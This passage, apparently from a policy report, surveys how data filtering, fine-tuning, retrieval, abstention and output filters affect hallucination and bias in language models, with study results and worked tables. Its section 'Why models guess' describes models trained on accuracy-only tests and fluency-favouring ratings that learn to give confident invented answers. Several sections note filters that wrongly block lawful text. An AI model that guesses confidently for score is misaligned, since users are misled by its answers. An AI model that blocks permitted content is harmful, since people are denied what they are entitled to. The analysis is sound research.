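The improvement probably doesn't come from removing false statements. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, because an invented story can be written in the same style as a true one. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such filters help by removing the worst text, and that the text they keep does not particularly resemble the reference text;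 one classifier had learned to favour short passages.

Some text was true when written but is false now. Longpre and colleagues trained models on crawls from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and found that each did worse on tests from other years, whether earlier or later. Further training on examples from the test's year did not close the gap. Replacing old pages with new ones should therefore improve a model's answers about this year's events but make its answers about events from ten years ago somewhat worse.

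Removing duplicates can also increase hallucination. The theorems on calibrated models imply that a model trained on error-free data still makes errors about facts that appear only once in it. In experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), repeating selected training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, though the paper warns that too much repetition could make a model worse at reasoning about new cases. *PretrainRL* (2026) also attributes factual errors more to uneven data and the training objective than to noisy text. But it advises against changing the mix of text, because this can introduce new biases, and instead adds a form of reinforcement learning to early training.

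### True facts that cause errors

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, so a developer could feasibly check every fact in them. But Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that correct examples can make a model less accurate.

They began by asking Google's PaLM 2-S, a base model, each of many factual questions repeatedly. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The copies learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. As they learned the unknown ones, they began to get questions wrong that the original model could answer. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted the results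 well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact lowers accuracy about as much as learning a known one raises it.

The damage was worst after 50 passes through the data, when a copy trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 56% of the questions that the original model had reliably got right. After the five to ten passes that gave the best results, it answered 96% of them correctly. A developer can avoid most of the harm by stopping early or by removing the unknown facts. Fact-checking would not have removed them, because they were true. Developers also cannot label a dataset safe for all models, because a fact that is familiar to one may be new to another.

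Later work has found a better remedy. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in the open models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, accuracy on previously learned facts fell from 93% to 78% as the model learned 8,000 new ones. The cause seems to be interference between similar names. When they taught a model that an invented city, Bergadena, was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes instead of city-like names, accuracy on the old facts barely fell, even after a million new ones.

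The proposed solution, self-distillation, penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. Without any change to the training data, this reduced the loss from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On a more realistic set of 15,000 instructions, again without changing the data, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

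A model's own text can even be better training material than verified text. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write biographies, and a checking program found that 30% of its claims were correct. After fine-tuning on the opening sections of Wikipedia biographies, 55% were correct. The researchers also trained a detector on a few hundred checked biographies and used it to remove claims from the model's own biographies that its internal activity suggested were false. After fine-tuning on the remaining text instead, 77% of the model's claims were correct.

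Much of this gain came from the model writing less. The original model made about 63 claims per biography and almost never declined to write one, while the best version made about 10 and declined 29% of requests. In the biographies it did write, false claims fell from roughly 44 to between two and three, but true claims also fell, from about 19 to 8. Fine-tuning on verified text worked less well than fine-tuning on the model's own filtered text, even though both led to similarly short answers. In one case, fine-tuning on accurate plot summaries reduced the share of correct claims that Llama 2 made about plots from 47% to 26%. These models all had about 7 billion parameters. Larger models contain more of the information in Wikipedia, so verified text may harm their accuracy less.

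### Whose text the filters remove

The blocklist for C4 contained words such as "sex" and "porn", and came from a project to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. Dodge and colleagues looked at 100,000 of the pages the blocklist had removed and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

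The blocklist also removed text by minorities. Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates a text's variety of English from patterns in tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

Quality classifiers are less crude, but they are also biased towards some kinds of text. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest; a doubling of local house prices, for example, went with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score. Together, the factors they measured explained only about 14% of the differences between schools. The subject of an article mattered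 far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored about 35 points higher than those about food.

More recent filters have not solved the problem. Deas, Vente and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality in *Data Caricatures* (2025), and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the mainstream variety. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a widely used pipeline that compares web pages with Wikipedia effectively removes minority dialects and less common languages.

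The direction of the bias depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on sentences that named a person. A word list removed 4.2% of those about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. A quality filter trained on popular web pages removed 33% of those about Western women and 45% of those about Western men. A developer can't correct for such effects without measuring them for each filter.

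### Why rebalancing is difficult

It is hard to add or repeat text from the groups that the filters remove, because web pages rarely have a label that gives the author's group. Deas and colleagues had native speakers check texts in C4 that the program used by Dodge's team had classified as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Among the texts classified with the highest confidence, the share was only 23%, and many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. A developer who tripled everything the program had flagged would mostly add junk. The 42% figure is also less certain, because some of the removed pages were probably not in the dialect.

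More text isn't necessarily better either. The native speakers thought that about half of the texts with real features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts. The speakers judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, although they hardly agreed on which ones.

A developer could instead choose more balanced sources. Dodge and colleagues found that a model trained on C4 tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% near "Arab". Articles from Al Jazeera did not have this gap. Including more of them might help, but the researchers did not test this, and they doubt that anyone could balance many groups at once by choosing websites.

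### Does a model need to see abuse?

Many developers also remove toxic text (profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening). Longpre and colleagues did this with Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. Removing more toxic text made their models generate less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4 and also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%. The models that recognised toxic text best were trained on data from which the least toxic pages had been removed. A company that wants a model to moderate a forum, or to check another model's answers for abuse, may therefore not want the data most heavily filtered for toxicity.

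Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked what happens after post-training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts some of the model's internal values away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. Lower scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, mean less toxic output:

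| Treatment | Clean data | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model worse, but it also made every treatment more effective. Li and colleagues think that a model that has seen more abuse represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, the benefit of steering began to shrink.

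This is good evidence that developers should not assume the cleanest data gives the least toxic product, but it comes from a very small model. It also concerns only offensive wording. A model that never insults anyone may still rank Emily's CV above Fatima's, and these experiments did not test for that.

### Rules about the data itself

Curation changes how often a model makes a mistake and what it generates by default. Curation can therefore help a provider reach a required rate, such as the 90% pass mark in China, but it cannot guarantee that a particular answer will be true or that a particular applicant will be treated fairly.

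Laws that regulate training data directly can fail to achieve even the more modest goal. China's 2023 draft would have required truthful training data, but in Gekhman's experiment, training on true facts made the model less accurate. The current national standard, part of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) series, requires providers to filter all their training data for illegal and unhealthy content, which includes discrimination, and accepts keyword filtering as one method. A provider could therefore comply by using a blocklist like C4's, which would remove much harmless text by and about minorities. The standard also limits illegal and unhealthy content to 5% of any one source. This would almost certainly rule out 4chan, even if a provider could show that training on it made the finished model less toxic.

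The duty in Article 10 of the EU AI Act to look for biases in the data fits the evidence better. However, a provider may need sensitive data, which the act restricts, to check whether a filter removes one group's text more often.

Outsiders can rarely judge whether a provider chose its filters well. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now tend not to publish their filtering code or its results. They found no mention of filtering for harmful content in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. A regulator could ask a provider to compare small models trained with and without a given filter. Li and colleagues trained each of their small models in under 12 hours on 16 chips, which any large provider can afford. However, an effect in a small model may not appear in a large one.

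## How far do retrieval and declining to answer reduce false statements?

However well a provider curates the training data, the model still answers from memory. The provider can give it documents to answer from (retrieval) or train it to decline to answer when it is uncertain (abstention). Both prevent many false statements. On one hard test from early 2026, web search cut a leading model's rate of unsupported claims from 60% to 30%. In a comparison by OpenAI, a model that declined about half of the questions made roughly a third as many errors as an older model that declined almost none, and gave nearly as many correct answers. But retrieval also introduces new errors, and abstention withholds some correct answers.

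### Where errors enter a retrieval system

A retrieval system typically turns the user's question into a search query, searches a collection of documents, selects the most promising passages, has the model write an answer from them, and attaches citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested retrieval tools for lawyers and found errors that seem to have arisen at each step.

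To write a good query, the system has to identify what the question is about. In one test, the question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depends on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

Many systems then convert the query and every document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and fetch the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. But similar texts can be about different things. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept.

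Names cause the same problem. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The search probably matched this case because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times. A system that searches for a private individual could find a namesake's criminal record in the same way.

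A passage can also be on the right subject but not apply to the question. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the tax court. The excerpt the system gave the model may have left out the part that showed the difference.

A model can misread documents even when it retrieves the right ones. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing an announcement by the game's developer. Ask Practical Law AI presented a legal test for abortion restrictions as current, although the US Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022 and all three articles the tool cited discussed that change.

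Finally, a citation can point to a real document that does not support the claim. Such errors are harder to spot than an invented case because the reader has to open the source and understand it. Westlaw's tool also based some claims on overruled cases but did not cite those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any to overruled cases. If so, the claims most likely to be false would have no source to check.

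### The test of legal research tools

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters had made similar promises. Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024 by putting 202 questions to three commercial tools. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad. The questions included 80 on general research, 70 that depended on the date or jurisdiction, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 with a false premise.

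Legal experts graded every response by hand. They counted a response as accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source. They counted it as a hallucination if it made a false statement or attributed a true one to a source that did not support it. Another grader independently checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the verdicts in it.

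| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without any documents. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it often didn't answer, and nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's answers had more chances to include a false claim because they were the longest, at about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

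Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, as its model often had relevant documents but misinterpreted them. A better search engine would therefore have prevented few of Westlaw's hallucinations.

The researchers chose hard questions, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary legal work. The tools have also changed since 2024. The study is now more useful for explaining how retrieval fails than for judging any current product.

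### How search-equipped systems perform now

Retrieval works best for short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking, with web search, answers 95.1% of the questions in SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, so the model could hardly have scored much higher. Google's FACTS benchmark also shows a large benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, although the two parts of the test use different questions.

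Fan and colleagues designed a much harder test. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the tested models had to cite sources. An automatic judge then fetched those sources, including PDFs, and checked a sample of claims against them. A claim failed if the source did not exist or did not support it, so some of the failures may have been true statements. For programming, the judge counted responses with invented software packages or functions. The table gives failure rates for the two models that the researchers tested both ways:

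| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped greatly with papers and guidelines, but it made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 slightly worse at programming. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

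On the research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2's rate of invented or wrong references from 28% to 6%, but 52% of its claims still went beyond what the cited source supported. One reason is that the models often could not open the PDFs they found. A search result may contain a paper's title and abstract, and the model then fills in the details. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer also reappeared later in the conversation.

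Retrieval systems still make unsupported claims about law even when the collection contains only the relevant statute. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on the GDPR in English and a civil code in French. Each system combined one of four models with either BM25, which matches keywords, or E5, which uses embeddings. The best combination, GPT-5 with BM25, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers about the GDPR and 8% of those about the civil code. The worst combinations made at least one in nearly half of their answers.

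Only 1.5% of the best system's individual claims about the GDPR lacked support, but its answers contained about 18 claims each. Replacing keyword search with embeddings raised the system's share of faulty answers from 20% to 36%. With Mixtral, an open model, on the civil code, the same change reduced the share from 41% to 14%. A provider therefore cannot assume that one search method is generally better and has to test each method with the model and legal texts its product will use. These measurements are rough, however. A count of only the claims that contradict the evidence should never exceed a count that also includes claims lacking support, yet for the best system on the civil code the stricter count gives 17% and the looser one 8%.

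Models that use search can still cite pages that do not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with real search results still invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on academic references and found that 14% to 95% of the citations were invalid and that online search had no consistent effect. This last finding seems to conflict with the sharp fall in bad references that Fan and colleagues measured. A likely explanation is that a model with access to search can still write a reference from memory.

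People rely on these references. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) documents more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number grows every year. A provider can check the model's answer after it is written, and can also train the model not to answer when the search finds nothing suitable.

### Why models guess

The theorem that calibrated models must make errors applies only to base models, so post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to do this because developers train and select models to do well on tests that reward guessing.

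Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays will occasionally earn the point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing can only improve its expected score, however unsure it is. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, and again blame tests that measure only accuracy.

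Human ratings can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often rate a confident, fluent answer above a hesitant one. Post-training on these ratings then makes confident answers more probable, even when they are invented.

Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive. If a search finds nothing useful, a model still scores higher on such a test, on average, by guessing than by reporting that it found nothing.

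### A scoring rule that rewards abstention

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means when p/(1 − p) is greater than c. To make the model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the tester therefore sets the penalty at:

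c = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, it is zero. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and 90% gives 9.

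The choice of penalty can change which model looks best. The net score that Artificial Analysis uses deducts one point per wrong answer, so it rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this measure, but with a penalty of 9, its answers (79% right and about 12% wrong) would score 79 − 108 = −29, while a system that declined every question would score zero. A Gemini 4 model with a 4% hallucination rate would score above zero if it got more than about 27% of the questions right. This comparison is slightly unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have abstained more often if the test instructions had stated the larger penalty.

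Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters for that reason. If developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, no model can be best for every purpose. When the penalty is stated, a single model could answer freely at a confidence threshold of 50% and cautiously at 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration, but don't claim that existing models have it. An auditor could test for it by asking the same questions with different thresholds.

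### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

OpenAI published an example alongside the 2025 paper. On SimpleQA without search, two of its small models gave almost the same number of correct answers, but the older o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong ones as gpt-5-thinking-mini. The table also includes two 2026 models:

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong share of answers given |
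|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's hardest questions | 60% | 27% | 13% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% (includes partial answers) | 13% |

Under a duty to avoid false statements, gpt-5-thinking-mini is far better than o4-mini, although it ranks lower on accuracy. It makes 49 fewer errors per 100 questions and gives only two fewer correct answers. But it still declines too few questions. More than half of the answers it gave were wrong, so even with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

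The 2026 models were evaluated on different tests, so their rows show only the balance between errors and abstentions. Both answer correctly much more often than the small OpenAI models, but they still give a wrong answer more often than they abstain.

Abstention is hardest when a model has only a little information about a subject. Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because their training data contained traces of the real items. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about languages. A model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, but a model trained on some Māori has to assess whether that is enough to answer.

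### What abstention costs

Suppose users ask a well-calibrated system 1,000 questions. It is 99% sure of its answers to 600 of them, 80% sure of 200 and 40% sure of the other 200. The provider can choose when it should answer:

| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 1,000 | 834 | 166 | 16.6% |
| Answer if more than 75% sure | 800 | 754 | 46 | 5.8% |
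| Answer if more than 90% sure | 600 | 594 | 6 | 1% |

The 75% threshold avoids 120 wrong answers but withholds 80 right ones, which seems worthwhile for most purposes. Raising the threshold to 90% avoids another 40 errors but withholds 160 more correct answers. Each further increase withholds more correct answers per error avoided, because the remaining answers are increasingly likely to be right. Losing four correct answers to avoid one false one may be worthwhile for a question about a drug dose, since the user can ask a pharmacist, but it is not worthwhile for a pub quiz.

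The loss can also differ between languages. Suppose the same system receives 1,000 questions in Somali, and its confidence is 99% on only 200 of them, 80% on 400 and 40% on 400. With a 90% threshold, 1% of its answers are wrong in both languages, but it answers 600 questions in English and only 200 in Somali. If the provider lowers the Somali threshold to 75%, the system answers 600 questions in each language, but nearly 14% of its Somali answers are wrong. To offer Somali speakers the same service, the provider has to improve how well the system handles Somali or give it better documents.

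These numbers are invented, but real systems also perform unevenly. In the 2026 audit of voting information, for example, the chatbots did worse in Spanish than in English. Das and colleagues found that questions phrased as a citizen or an official might ask them generally produced more hallucinations than questions phrased as a legal expert would. If a system's confidence reflects such differences, it will decline to answer laypeople more often than lawyers, who have other ways to find the answer. Using the same confidence threshold for everyone could even amount to indirect discrimination if equality law covers the service and most of the people left without answers belong to one ethnic group.

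### What a legal duty would have to specify

A law could let providers meet an accuracy duty by having their systems decline to answer, but it would have to set a minimum confidence level for answering. Kalai and colleagues think the penalty for a wrong answer should ideally reflect the harm it would do, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the use. A regulator responsible for one field, such as medicines or benefits advice, has an easier task and could reasonably set a 99% threshold for answers about doses and a lower one for answers about opening hours.

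A law that sets only a confidence threshold relies on the model's own estimate of its accuracy, which may be wrong. An overconfident model might give its answers a 90% chance of being right when only 70% of them are. The law should therefore set a maximum error rate for the answers given as well, which an outside tester can measure. It should also set a minimum share of questions that the system must answer, because otherwise a provider could comply with a chatbot that declines nearly everything. China's national standard already limits refusals, but only for a bank of questions that a model should answer.

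The law must also define the domain and what counts as an error. An average over all subjects could hide a high error rate in medicine behind a low one in geography. A limit of 1% per claim is much looser than 1% per answer. If errors are independent, an answer with 18 claims, each with a 1% chance of error, has about a 17% chance of containing at least one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable unless the source has authority for that jurisdiction, date and court. A tester who checked only whether the cited case existed would miss most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues found.

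A workable rule for a benefits advice service, for example, might require that at most 1% of its answers contain a false statement about the rules in force where the user lives, and that the service answer at least 80% of the questions that official guidance covers. The provider would have to meet both thresholds separately in each language it offers. Such a rule is a duty of result that applies to rates rather than to each answer.

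## What can filters on finished outputs catch?

An output filter checks an answer after the model writes it, and can block it, delete part of it or choose a better one. Filters can catch many insults and false claims, but they also block lawful text, and some block one group's text more often than another's. A filter that checks one answer at a time cannot detect discrimination that appears only across many answers.

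### Word lists, classifiers and claim checkers

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any answer containing a listed term, such as a slur or the name of someone the model has made false statements about. Word lists are fast and predictable, but they don't account for meaning, so they block a history lesson that quotes a slur and let through a demeaning sentence made of ordinary words.

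A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score text, usually from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The provider chooses a threshold and blocks everything above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Many newer classifiers are themselves language models, known as guard models. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, used the guard model ShieldGemma to score both the user's messages and the replies. The test ended the conversation if either score reached 0.5, but some biased answers still got through.

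Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared a word list, an ordinary classifier and three guard models. They used harmless sentences that look hateful, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", and hateful sentences without slurs or swear words. These are the English results for four of the filters:

| Filter | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
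|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (guard model) | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard (guard model) | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The two guard models differ mainly in how readily they flag sentences, because they are about equally good at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. Given one of each, PolyGuard scores the hateful sentence higher 87% of the time and Qwen3Guard-8B 84% of the time. The ordinary classifier does so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A longer word list doesn't help much. Putting common words back on the list reduced the share of hateful sentences it missed to 45.7%, but it then flagged 70.2% of the harmless ones.

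The test sentences are deliberately difficult, so filters would make fewer mistakes on ordinary text. The guard models were also built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Sabadin and Harding work for a company that makes moderation systems, so they have an interest in showing that existing filters do badly, but they used public test sentences and open models.

None of these filters would catch a wrong date. For that, a provider needs a claim checker, which splits an answer into separate claims, looks for text in a source that supports each one, and deletes any claim without support. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims. The checker can still pass a false claim if the source is wrong, or delete a true one if the source leaves it out.

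The checker can be small. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another did so at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### A guarantee from deleting claims

A checker has to decide how much doubt about a claim is too much. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to choose the threshold so that a set share of answers, such as 90%, contains no false claims. Their method, conformal factuality, has three steps:

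1. GPT-4 answers a question and then splits its answer into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 answers the same question five more times, and the score is the number of those answers that contain the claim. Invented details, like the three wrong birthdays that a model gave for Kalai, tend to change from one answer to the next.
3. The system deletes every claim that scores below the threshold and merges the rest into a new answer.

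To set the threshold, people first use outside sources to check the claims in the model's answers to a set of calibration questions. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. Suppose an answer contains four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the one that scored 2 is false. The lowest threshold that removes it is 3, which also removes the true claim that scored 1.

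With n calibration questions and an acceptable error rate of α, the system uses the kth lowest of these safe thresholds, where:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. A new question has its own lowest safe threshold, which nobody knows. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th, in which case the system deletes every false claim. In general:

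P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

This holds no matter how bad the model is, even if the confidence scores are random. Unreliable scores only make the system delete more text.

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the users' questions are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they are random draws from the same pool. A threshold set on questions about celebrities therefore comes with no guarantee for questions about village mayors. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all questions. If four-fifths of the questions are about celebrities, a system could meet a 90% target with 99% of its answers about celebrities free of false claims but only 54% of its other answers.

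The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 questions for each task, and repeatedly used half to set the threshold and half to test it. The share of fully correct answers varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a provider that aims for 80% could easily end up with 71%. More calibration questions would reduce this variation, and strict targets also require more of them. With n calibration questions, the permitted error rate α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a provider that wants 99.9% of its answers to be free of false claims must have people check at least 999 answers.

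### How much text the guarantee costs

Before filtering, only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto raised this to about 80% by deleting roughly half of the claims. For example, their filter removed the date and place of birth from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*. On questions people typed into Google, where about three-quarters of the answers were already correct, the method gained about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it gained about as much and removed only a tenth of the claims. Newer models make fewer false claims, so filtering would probably remove less of their text.

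An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. Chen and colleagues tested the method on open models given suitable reference documents and found that strict targets often left answers empty or too vague to be useful. A filter like this can only delete text, so if a chatbot leaves out the deadline for registering to vote, the filter won't add it.

Chen and colleagues also tested the guarantee when its underlying assumption did not hold. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also sharply reduced that share. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target but left many more answers empty. A provider would therefore have to recalibrate whenever it changes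 the model or its users start to ask different questions.

Later versions address some of these problems. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes work by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to subgroups of questions, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) enforces it separately for each group. Separate guarantees would keep good results in English from offsetting bad ones in Spanish, but each group needs enough checked examples of its own.

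*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that checking claims one by one works for biographies but not for arguments, where a step may depend on an earlier step that the filter has deleted. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to whole chains of reasoning, although the system has to know which steps depend on which. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) aims for 90% and 95% on questions that require several documents, but its test had only 60 questions.

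Conformal factuality controls the share of answers that contain errors, so it suits a law that caps that share, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

### Why most blocked answers can be lawful

Filters that block whole answers have another problem when unlawful outputs are rare. Suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which 0.5% are unlawful. The filter catches 95% of the unlawful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

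| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Lawful | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,650 | 975,350 | 1,000,000 |

The filter classifies about 98% of outputs correctly, but about four in five of the outputs it blocks are lawful, because there are 199 lawful outputs for every unlawful one and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of the lawful ones.

The filter still reduces the number of unlawful outputs that reach users by 95%. Only about one in 3,900 released outputs is unlawful, so a provider required to keep the rate below one in a thousand would now comply. If the duty covered every output, the provider would still commit 250 breaches.

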